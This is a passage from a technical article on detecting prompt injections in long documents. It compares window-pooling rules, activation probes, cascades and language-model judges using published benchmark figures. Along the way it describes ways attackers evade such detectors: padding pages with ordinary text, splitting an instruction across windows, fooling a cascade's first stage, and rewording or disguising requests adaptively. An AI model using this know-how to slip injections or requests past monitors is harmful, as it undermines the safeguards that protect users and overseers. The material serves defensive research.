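| 200,000 tokens, stride 256 | 781 | 54% | over 99.9% | 0.0013% |

A false positive rate of 0.013% per window allows one false alarm in about 7,800 harmless windows. Vendors usually publish recall at much higher false positive rates. Meta reports 97.5% recall for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model at a 1% false positive rate on its own benchmark. If that rate carried over to windows, the application would block more than half of all harmless 20,000-token reports. A stricter threshold would reduce recall, but the published figure doesn't show by how much.

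Wider windows reduce *n*, but they also put more harmless text around the injection. Liu and colleagues found that larger segments produced fewer false alarms and more misses for most of the detectors they tested.

### When false alarms cluster

A detector's errors on windows of the same document are rarely independent. It might wrongly flag every page of a security manual and no page of a cookbook. If false alarms cluster in a few documents, the application wrongly flags fewer documents than the formula predicts. If all windows of a document err together or not at all, the false alarm rate per document is *a*, whatever the document's length.

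Liu's tests on tool outputs allow a rough check of the formula. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo and 675 from τ-bench, two collections of test tasks for agents. These calls produced 339 harmless outputs for AgentDojo and 1,533 for τ-bench, or about 3.5 and 2.3 per task. Liu counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs, which is the maximum rule applied to a task. The table compares Liu's measurements with what the formula predicts from the average number of outputs per task.

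| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Protect AI v1, τ-bench | 5.1% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| Protect AI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |

Protect AI's first detector falsely flagged 12 AgentDojo outputs, each in a different task. On τ-bench, it flagged about 78 outputs in only 46 tasks. The same detector can therefore match the formula on one kind of text and fall well below it on another. The number of outputs also varies by task, which lowers the measured share somewhat even when errors are independent, so clustering may not explain the whole gap in the last two rows.

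Windows from one document have more in common than separate tool outputs do, so their false positives probably cluster more. Clustering lowers the overall rate of wrongly blocked documents but concentrates the errors on particular users. Someone who works with security manuals all day may find most of their documents blocked, even though the overall false positive rate looks acceptable.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

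Szczepaniak and colleagues measured the effect of length on DeFuse, a detector they built for conditional injections. DeFuse moves a 15-word window through the text five words at a time, converts each window to a vector, scores it with a linear classifier, and takes the maximum score. It needs no GPU and processed 2,000 words in about 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

The experiment covered seven document lengths, with 500 harmless documents and 500 injected ones at each. All the documents were slices of one collection of emails, so that they differed mainly in length, and the injection was always in the middle. The last column below shows the results of the formula above with a constant false alarm rate of 2% per window, and isn't from the paper.

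| Words | Windows in a harmless document | AUC | False positives at full recall | False positives at threshold 0.5 | Formula at *a* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 0.2% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 1.0000 | 0.2% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 0.9997 | 13.0% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 5.6% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.9986 | 28.2% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
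| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 29.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means every attacked document outranks every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

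The AUC barely falls, from 1.0000 to 0.9978, while the false positive rate at full recall rises from 0.2% to 29.6%, because the two metrics weight rare failures differently. At 2,000 words there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of an attacked and a harmless document, and an AUC of 0.9978 means that about 550 of these pairs are in the wrong order. Full recall requires a threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring attacked document, and 148 of the 500 harmless documents scored at least that high.

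The other attacked documents scored much higher. At 2,000 words, 484 of the 500 scored above every harmless document, so a well-placed threshold would have caught 96.8% of attacks without a false alarm. The false positive rate at full recall is also unstable because it depends on one attacked document in 500, which may be why it dips at 500 words. A developer should therefore ask for recall at a stated low false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also distinguishes how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it decides which ones to block.

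The column for a threshold of 0.5 shows the effect of ignoring text length. DeFuse flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word texts and every harmless 2,000-word text. The formula closely matches these rates for texts of 100 words or more, even though DeFuse's windows overlap heavily, so their errors can't be independent. The 2% is best understood as an effective rate that already includes the overlap. The fit is probably this good because all the texts came from similar emails.

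DeFuse's near-perfect AUC warrants some caution because the test injections came from the same generator as its training data. When Szczepaniak and colleagues built injections from phrases absent from that training data, DeFuse's AUC fell to 0.977, and it caught 88.0% of them at a 4.7% false positive rate. They did not test it against attackers who reword injections to evade it.

### Thresholds for each length

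The safest way to set a threshold is to measure it on whole documents. The developer collects harmless documents of about the same length, runs the classifier on all their windows, and records each document's highest score. For a 1% false positive rate with 1,000 documents, the developer sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest of those scores, then repeats the process for other document lengths. This method doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the recorded scores already reflect any clustering.

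A hundred documents per length are too few for a 1% false-alarm target, because the threshold would depend on a single document. Even with 1,000, chance could easily move the number of false alarms from ten to seven or thirteen. If long documents are scarce, the developer can estimate the false-alarm rate per window from shorter ones and use the formula, but the result is only a starting point.

The false positive rate depends on more than document length. Szczepaniak and colleagues set one threshold for a 5% false positive rate on Enron emails and applied it to five collections at their natural lengths. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions, which assume that every collection has the same window rate as the Enron emails.

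| Collection | Typical number of windows | False positives predicted from length | False positives measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 38 | 5.8% (reference) | 5.8% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 38 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| C4 (web pages) | 40 | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 193 | 26% | 46.0% |
| GovReport (government reports) | 1,335 | 88% | 83.9% |

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to window count, not subject matter. Length does account for the whole increase in the government reports, but the web pages are about as long as the Enron emails and set off three times as many false alarms. The predictions are rough because lengths vary within each collection, but the type of text seems to matter too. A developer should therefore group harmless documents by source as well as by length.

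If the threshold is higher for long documents, an attacker who controls a page could add ordinary text to get an injection past the classifier. On Enron emails, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate was 0.8985 for texts cut to 100 words and 0.9379 for emails at full length. An injection whose highest-scoring window scores 0.92 would be flagged in a short page but missed in a longer one. DeFuse missed few additional injections this way, because most scored far above the harmless text. A detector that separates the two less clearly would miss more. The developer could instead keep the lower threshold and send flagged documents to a better classifier, so that a false alarm uses extra computation but doesn't block a user.

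Thresholds also stop working when many scores reach the top of the scale. DeFuse scored 4.5% of harmless outputs from agents' tools at 0.9999 or higher, so no usable threshold gave a 1% false positive rate. The threshold with the nearest lower rate let through most of the attacks that worked without any defence. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

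### Training a detector for the maximum rule

*BrowseSafe++* includes a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, that applies the maximum rule to whole web pages. The detector is a language model with 0.8 billion parameters and a single output score. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, and the two pages in a pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites.

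During training, the detector receives a crop centred on the injection and the matching region of the clean page, rather than whole pages. The clean crop matters because ordinary pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as "click here to log in". If the attacked and harmless examples came from different pages, the detector could learn to recognise topics or layouts instead of attacks.

The training process penalises wrong labels, and it adds a penalty when the attacked crop doesn't score clearly higher than its clean partner. Let *f*₊ be the score of the attacked crop and *f*₋ that of the clean one, both as logits, the raw numbers that a classifier produces before it converts them to probabilities. The added penalty is

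0.75 × ln(1 + e^(0.5 − *f*₊ + *f*₋)).

If both crops score 2, the penalty is 0.73. If the attacked crop scores 2 and the clean crop scores −1, the penalty falls to 0.06. So the detector can lower the penalty only by responding to the injection, which is the difference between the crops.

At test time, the detector scores the whole page in overlapping 512-token windows and gives the page its highest window score. The test covers 9,175 pairs in three text forms: HTML source code, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), and the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers build for screen readers. Each form has its own threshold, set using pages outside the test set.

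| Page view | F1 | False positive rate | Time per page on one GPU | F1 at a stricter threshold | False positive rate at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 213 ms | 98.19 | 0.83% |
| Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 81 ms | 90.58 | 0.88% |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 144 ms | 90.39 | 1.24% |

Half of the test pages contain an attack, so recall can be calculated from the other figures. The stricter threshold cuts recall from about 94% to 84% for Markdown, and by less than one percentage point for HTML.

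HTML pages take the longest to process, presumably because they have the most windows, yet they cause the fewest false alarms. More windows need not mean more false alarms if each window is easier to judge, and markup may make this easier by helping the detector tell a button label from an instruction hidden in a comment. Inserting the injections may also have left traces in the source code that conversion to Markdown removes, in which case the HTML results would be too optimistic.

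BrowseSafe-Guard has a higher F1 than GPT-6 Astra and the other general models in the benchmark, but it was trained on pages from the same collection. It also did poorly against attackers who could revise their text. *BrowseSafe++* placed it in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and allowed up to 64 attempts per task. Attacks succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. Under the maximum rule, an attacker only has to bring the highest-scoring window below the threshold.

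The benchmark also shows the effect of applying the maximum rule across three forms of each page. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single form and 87.68% when a flag in any form counted. The rule also combines false alarms. The model flagged 34.95% of harmless accessibility trees, so its combined false alarm rate is at least that high.

The text detector takes only its final step from multiple-instance learning, because its training data specify where each injection is. *BrowseSafe++* also has a screenshot detector that uses multiple-instance learning in training. It divides each screenshot into tiles and trains on the highest tile score, so it has to learn where the injection is. It reached an F1 of 93.32 at a 6.08% false positive rate.

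Training on document labels alone is useful when nobody has marked the hostile passages, but storing every window's intermediate results takes a lot of memory. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) solves this by first scoring all the windows without storing those results, then running the model again on only the few windows that decide the outcome. The longest document in the paper had over 880,000 tokens.

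A model trained this way can classify a document correctly while misclassifying its passages. MIL-BERT, trained on the political leaning of news sources, reached an F1 score of 0.87 out of 1 for sources but only 0.39 for individual articles. An injection detector with the same weakness might learn which kinds of websites carry injections and miss one on an unfamiliar site.

### Evidence spread over several windows

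The maximum rule fails when no single window contains enough evidence. Suppose an attacker divides an instruction among three windows that score 0.45 each, and the other seven windows score 0.03 each. The maximum is 0.45, so the document passes at a threshold of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found that thinly spread instructions can get past a classifier this way.

Noisy-OR gives this document 0.87 and would flag it, but it would also flag many long harmless documents. The mean of its top three window scores is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.4 would catch both this attack and the single injection from the first table (0.413). That threshold would also flag any harmless document with three slightly odd windows.

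None of the rules so far uses the relationship between the text in different windows. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) requires a rule to give the same result regardless of the order of the items, and the maximum, the mean and noisy-OR all do. They therefore can't use the fact that one window defines a code word and a later one contains an instruction for the model to act on it.

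One remedy is a second model that reads the windows' summary vectors in order. *LexGLUE* (2021), a benchmark of legal texts, compared such a two-level model, which could read up to 64 segments of 128 tokens, with one that read only the first 512 tokens. The two-level model scored 10.2 and 7.5 percentage points higher on two tasks about human-rights cases, where the model had to combine distant facts, and 4.9 points higher on sorting US Supreme Court cases by topic. Some of the gain must come simply from reading more text.

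Another remedy is to select the most suspicious passages and classify them together in a second pass. *The Power of Selecting Key Blocks with Local Pre-ranking* (Li, Popa and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method for document search. Its system ranks the blocks of a long document by how well they match a query, then joins the best few into a short document for a BERT model to score. An injection detector has no query, but it could rank passages by its own window scores. CogLTX, a system tested in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022), trains one model to select key sentences and another to classify the selection.

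The joined text has to fit within the classifier's 512-token limit. Two full windows are too long, so the developer would have to join shorter pieces, such as four blocks of 128 tokens, or use a second classifier with a larger limit. Keeping the pieces in their original order preserves any instruction that runs from one to the next. Joining distant sentences can create an instruction that the document never contained, so this step needs its own threshold.

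These methods assume that a few passages contain what matters, as *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (2023) explains. *Breaking the Token Barrier* (2023) describes two simple systems that read a document's opening plus either key sentences or random text. In results that Cadigan and colleagues reproduce, random text did slightly better on book summaries (59.36 against 58.94) and on European legislation (73.22 against 72.87). The subject of a law is apparent almost anywhere in it, so the choice of sentences hardly matters. An injection may be in only one place, so experiments on ordinary classification are weak evidence of how well the selection would work for finding one.

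A simpler option is to reread the highest-scoring window together with the windows before and after it. For 512-token windows without overlap, this means reading another 1,536 tokens, or about 7.7% of the 20,000-token report. This can rejoin an instruction split between neighboring windows or show that a suspicious sentence is part of a manual, but it can't connect parts of an instruction that are 20 pages apart.

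The cited studies of second-level models and joint rereading covered legal texts, search and topic classification, but not injected instructions. Both forms of rereading also use first-pass scores to select windows, so they can miss an instruction split across windows if each part scores as low as ordinary text. A developer can test this by splitting known injections across two or three windows and checking how often all the parts rank high enough to be reread.

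## Cheap checks on every token, with costly checks for doubtful cases

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations instead of the text. The main model has to compute those activations anyway, so a probe can score every token of a long document with little extra computation. In a two-step arrangement called a cascade, the application then sends only doubtful documents to a slower, more accurate classifier.

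### Reusing the main model's computation

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called the token's activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the token. The weights come from training on examples of attacks and harmless text, which doesn't change the main model.

A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the main model. The paper gives a figure of 0.1% for a probe, but only as an illustration, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar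 and colleagues, 2025) found that probes matched the performance of medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation.

A probe can also use more context than a 512-token classifier. The main model processes text from left to right, so a token's activations can reflect any earlier part of the document. If the title identifies the text as a software manual, that can still affect the probe's scores 15,000 tokens later.

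Probes require access to the main model's activations. A company that runs its own model has this access, but a developer using a provider's API usually doesn't. The developer could run an open model just to get activations, but would then pay to process the full document a second time.

The main model also has to read a document before a probe can score it, so the application can't keep the text away from the model. It can still block the request before any damage is done, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word or calls a tool. But blocking at that point doesn't save the compute used to read the prompt. If the application stores the model's computation for a document that many people open, it should store the probe's score too, because the model won't produce the activations again.

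### Pooling token scores

The developer needs one score for the whole document. Call the number of tokens *n* and the score of token *j* *s*ⱼ, where a positive score points to an attack and a negative one to harmless text. Mean pooling takes the plain average:

*f* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, *y*ⱼ. One learned vector, *v*, converts this list into the token's score, *s*ⱼ = *v* · *y*ⱼ. Another, *q*, converts it into a weight, *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ). Then

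*f* = Σ *a*ⱼ *s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ,

where both sums run over all tokens. A probe can have several heads, each with its own *q* and *v*, and add up their results. A program only has to keep the two running sums for each head, so the work grows in proportion to the document's length.

MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, adds up the highest token score from each head:

*f* = Σₕ maxⱼ *s*ₕⱼ,

where *s*ₕⱼ is the score that head *h* gives to token *j*.

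The maximum of rolling means lies between averaging everything and trusting a single token. It averages the scores in every run of *w* consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. With attention weights, each head computes

*f* = max over *t* of (Σ *a*ⱼ *s*ⱼ / Σ *a*ⱼ), for *j* from *t* − *w* + 1 to *t*.

McKenzie and colleagues used plain averages over runs of 40 tokens, while Kramár and colleagues added attention weights and shortened the runs to ten tokens. The method resembles the maximum rule over windows, except that a new run starts at every token.

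Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential moving average, in which the newest token counts for half and the previous average for the other half:

*e*ⱼ = 0.5 × *s*ⱼ + 0.5 × *e*ⱼ₋₁.

The document's score is the highest *e*ⱼ.

A single odd token affects these rules very differently. If one token scores +8 and all the others score −1, the document's score is 8 with a one-head MultiMax probe, 3.5 with the moving average, and −0.1 with a ten-token rolling mean with equal weights. With a threshold of 0, only the rolling mean would let the document pass.

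### How length dilutes a short passage

Mean pooling fails on long documents for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score +8 each, and every other token scores −1. The average over *n* tokens is

(50 × 8 − (*n* − 50)) / *n* = 450/*n* − 1,

which is positive only if the document has fewer than 450 tokens. The table compares mean pooling with an attention probe that gives each attack token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, and with a ten-token rolling mean.

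| Tokens in the document | Mean pooling | Attention pooling | Maximum of rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +1.25 | +7.74 | +8 |
| 500 | −0.1 | +7.26 | +8 |
| 20,000 | −0.9775 | +0.80 | +8 |
| 900,000 | −0.9995 | −0.95 | +8 |

As with the mean of window scores, a lower threshold wouldn't help, because in 900,000 tokens the attack changes the average by only 0.0005.

Attention pooling resists dilution in longer text, but only up to a point. To bring the score above zero, each attack token needs just over 1.1 times the weight of an ordinary token in a 500-token text, but about 2,250 times in a 900,000-token text. Training a probe only on short text therefore does little to produce the sharper weighting that long text requires.

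Dilution can also weaken training. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, studied detectors of false statements in a language model's answers, where the evidence may also lie in a few tokens. They compared the gradients, which determine how much the detector's weights change after each example, under maximum and mean pooling. If only *m* of *n* tokens carry signal, the squared size of the gradient is larger under maximum pooling by a factor that grows at least in proportion to (*n*/*m*)². The proof assumes that the other tokens contribute nothing, which isn't exactly true of real text. The result suggests that adding long documents to the training data may not be enough to fix a probe that averages over tokens.

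### Google DeepMind's tests on near-million-token prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of these pooling rules on prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were trained to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, almost all of them single short prompts.

The team made long, harmless test prompts by combining ordinary coding questions with the contents of several GitHub repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made the attack prompts in a similar way, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

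| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Rolling-means attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention probe with long training text | 1.34% | 1.17% |
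| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a detection prompt | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The first two rows match the dilution arithmetic. Attention pooling raised no false alarms in these results and missed most of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that it raises too many alarms on long text.

The rolling-means probe, which the team selected for further experiments, largely solved the problem without training on any long text. Nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/231, so the test probably contained 231 long attacks, of which this probe missed seven. Seven misses are too few to rank it against the other good methods, and the team also found no significant difference among its best probes.

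Taking a maximum over a very long text can cause many false alarms. The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82.14% of ordinary long ones. Two other MultiMax variants also missed no long attacks, with false positive rates of 6.53% and 43.97%. The team set every probe's threshold on data without long prompts, so these rates partly reflect thresholds suited only to short text, as with DeFuse. A separate threshold for long prompts might have reduced the false alarms but missed more attacks.

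Training an attention probe on long text also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations of prompts with up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system to keep moving them in and out. A better pooling rule achieved similar accuracy with much less effort.

The team also searched for probe designs automatically, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It started from a plain attention probe and, after trying about 2,500 designs, arrived at probes that take maximums over tokens, much like MultiMax. The score included errors on long prompts, so the search favoured designs that handled them.

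Across all the tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for Flash-Lite. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as either model. In the weighted error, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini against cyber misuse.

The results were much worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests as stories. A second check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Each rewrite was a single attempt, with no feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

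### What may not carry over to injected instructions

The probes in this study learned to recognise a harmful subject. A request for help with hacking is about hacking wherever it appears, but an injected instruction can be about anything. "Recommend this paper for acceptance" is harmless when an editor writes it, but it is an injection when it appears in the paper itself. A probe for injections has to detect that an instruction comes from the document rather than the user, and success at detecting cyberattack requests doesn't show that a probe can do this. The next section covers PIShield, which uses activations to detect injections.

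The long attacks may also have been easier to find than a typical injection. The harmful requests were at the start or end of the prompt or between repositories, never inside a file, and the surrounding text was mostly code. An attacker who controls a web page can put an instruction in the middle of a paragraph and match its wording to the text around it. The study therefore gives good evidence that max pooling prevents dilution, but weaker evidence about how many injections a probe would catch.

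### When the whole conversation matters

Maximum pooling doesn't always work best. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The researchers trained them on synthetic examples and tested them on six other collections of text, including medical notes and records of tool use.

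Attention pooling and mean pooling were among the best methods, along with a variant that weights each token by its own score. Taking the maximum or the maximum of rolling means worked nearly as well on one collection of medical dialogues but worse overall. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. For example, "It's getting worse" could refer to a rash or a television series, and you can't tell which from a single token.

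The two studies are compatible. Averaging helped in the high-stakes tests because the evidence was often spread across the text, but it diluted the evidence in the long cyber tests, where almost all the text was irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues also found ordinary attention pooling hard to beat on public datasets where the training and test texts were similar.

An injected paragraph in a 50-page report is closer to the cyber tests. But some injections resemble the high-stakes case, because a sentence such as "Delete all previous output" is an attack only in some documents. Activations may help here, since each token's activations already carry information from earlier text, but we would need to test whether they carry enough to recognise such an injection.

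Probes also missed many high-stakes cases when the false positive rate was held to 1%. The best probe caught 43% of them, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither should block users on its own. They recommended probes as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

### Two thresholds and a second classifier

In a cascade, the first classifier's score leads to one of three outcomes. The application passes a document that scores below the lower threshold and blocks one that scores above the upper threshold. It sends everything in between to the second classifier. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *d* of the documents, the expected cost per document is

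*c*₁ + *d* × *c*₂.

In Cunningham and colleagues' illustrative figures, a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of the main model and a large separate classifier adds 25%. If the probe sends 8% of documents to the classifier, the two together add 0.1% + 0.08 × 25% = 2.1%.

The formula assumes that the documents passed on are of average length. If the 8% passed on are ten times as long as the rest, they contain about 47% of the text, and the second classifier must read all of it. A developer who handles long documents should therefore calculate *d* as a share of tokens. The average also doesn't show how long individual users wait, because every doubtful document goes through both checks.

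A developer could instead send the second classifier only the text around the highest-scoring tokens. For the 20,000-token report, three 512-token windows would cover less than 8% of the text. As with sampling guided by a low-compute filter, the second classifier might never see the injected passage if the probe gives it a low score.

The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one has cleared. Suppose the first classifier receives 1,000 attacked documents, blocks 600, sends 300 to the second and clears 100. If the second catches 90% of those 300, the cascade catches 600 + 270 = 870. Even a perfect second classifier would raise the total only to 900.

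An attacker can therefore avoid the better classifier by making the first one confident that a document is harmless, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. The developer can reduce the lower threshold so that fewer documents are cleared, but this uses more compute. As with other partial checks, running the full check on a random sample of cleared documents can show what the first classifier misses.

### What cascades have achieved

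Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, their method starts by sending every prompt to Flash, then gradually uses the probe instead to classify the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts. Each step expands either the low-scoring or the high-scoring group, whichever adds less error per Flash call saved. This continues until the probe classifies every prompt, which gives the lowest error available for each number of Flash calls.

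At the best setting, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. This setting passed either 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the main results, or about 3%, according to an appendix. In another comparison, a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a simpler cascade in 2025. Its first stage could only clear a prompt or pass it to the second stage, a classifier as large as the main model. The task was to detect requests for information about biological weapons, including disguised requests from people who had tried to break earlier defences. The best first stages cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance.

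One successful first stage was the moving-average probe. On its own, it performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute, while the mean probe did worse than a classifier that used 0.6%. The other was a copy of the main model's last layer, which the team retrained as a classifier. It reuses the computation of all the earlier layers and, on its own, performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% of the main model's compute.

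The compute formula helps explain which first stage suits which budget. The retrained layer uses an illustrative 4.25% of the main model's compute, and the second stage uses 100%. With a total budget of 5%, the retrained layer can send only 0.75% of prompts to the second stage, while the moving-average probe can send 4.9%. The probe did better at budgets below 5%, and the retrained layer generally did better above that.

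Some of these cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage can clear harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, while missing few attacks. This benefit could disappear once attackers target the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this, and the people who wrote the disguised requests had been attacking other classifiers.

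McKenzie and colleagues also got better results from a cascade than from a probe or a language model alone. They ranked the texts by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Half of their test texts were high-stakes, so the two classes met in the middle of the ranking. If only 2% of documents contain an injection, the middle is almost entirely harmless text and the suspicious documents are near the top. A developer who copies this method then has to move the range sent to the language model toward the top.

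### Choosing detectors for each input

A fixed cascade always starts with the same classifier, even on attacks it handles badly. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, which instead chooses among several injection detectors for each input. Its pool includes a list of rules, several small classifiers and a detector that tracks a language model's attention. GPT-4o judges doubtful cases.

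SCOUT keeps a record of how every detector performed on 400 reference texts. For a new input, it finds the ten reference texts with the most similar structure. A language model with 4 billion parameters then uses the records to predict which detectors will be right and how long each will take. SCOUT runs the small detectors that are predicted to be right and combines their votes, giving more weight to those that have been more reliable. If the vote is too close, SCOUT runs the judge, but only if the judge is predicted to be right.

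The test had 450 inputs, of which 255 were attacks:

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Fixed cascade without predictions | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 46% reduction in successful attacks and a 40% reduction in time compared with GPT-4o. However, SCOUT would raise considerably more false alarms in ordinary use. With 20 attacked documents in 1,000, it would catch about one more attack than GPT-4o but raise about 71 false alarms instead of 21. Changing the voting threshold didn't solve this, because two lower settings flagged even more harmless inputs (12.8% and 20.5%), and higher settings took longer without reducing missed attacks or false alarms.

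SCOUT was faster than the fixed cascade and missed about seven fewer of the 255 attacks, a small difference on a small test. It saved time on all three external benchmarks, but its accuracy varied. On one benchmark, which tests conflicts between instructions from different sources, most of the small detectors performed close to chance, so SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o alone.

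SCOUT depends less on a single first classifier, but it still has the basic weakness of a cascade. If the chosen detectors all classify an attack as harmless, the judge never receives it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attacks on the selection process. SCOUT also selects detectors, not passages, so a detector that truncates its input would still miss an injection on page 30.

### Language models as the second stage

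A large language model is a natural second classifier because it can read long text and follow a detailed description of what to look for. But Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, trace injections to current models' imperfect separation of instructions from data. A language model used as a classifier has the same weakness, so an attacker can try to influence its verdict as well as the main model's answer.

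Asking a model only for a verdict seems to help, since the models in *BrowseSafe++* usually recognised the injections they had followed. For about a quarter of those injections, though, a second call to the same model would also have failed.

Shi and colleagues tested a separate language model that received the full prompt, including a retrieved email, and judged whether it contained an injection. In tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 95.7% to 97.6% of attacks but also flagged 31.1% of harmless cases. In tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 63.6% to 89.0% of attacks and flagged 82.1% of harmless cases. Many of the false alarms probably occurred because the harmless emails were spam and the team used a model trained to find policy violations.

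A cascade limits the damage from such a judge but doesn't eliminate it. If the first stage sends 8% of harmless documents to the judge, and the judge wrongly flags 31.1% of those, the application blocks about 2.5% of all harmless documents. The real share could be higher, since the first stage sends the judge the documents that are hardest to classify.

Another version of the classifier reads only the user's request and the main model's response, not the untrusted text, and checks whether the response makes sense for that request. If the user asked for a summary and the model tries to forward private emails, the mismatch is obvious without the document. This prevents the attacker from addressing the classifier directly, though the main model's response could still contain some of the attacker's wording.

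This check can run only after the main model has responded, so the application has to hold back any action until the check finishes. It also misses attacks whose results look normal. For example, a favourable review is a plausible answer to a request for a review, even if it resulted from a hidden instruction in the paper.

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences, including both of these classifiers, against three automated attack methods. When the attacks could adjust to the defence, they did at least as well as before in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack. A second stage that performs well on a fixed set of injections may therefore do worse against an attacker who can test against it.

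## Measured detection rates on long documents

Most published detection rates come from texts that fit into a single window. The most direct evidence on longer texts comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran nine detectors on LongPIBench. Every detector either missed a large share of the attacks or flagged a large share of the harmless documents.

### Four tasks and one kind of attack

In LongPIBench, the attacker tries to make a main model rate a research paper 8 or 9 out of 9, judge a résumé "qualified", include a link in its summary of an email thread, or approve a code change. GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents for each of these four tasks, building them up in stages to keep them coherent. The real documents include 100 rejected submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, along with résumés from a job site, Enron emails and code changes from GitHub.

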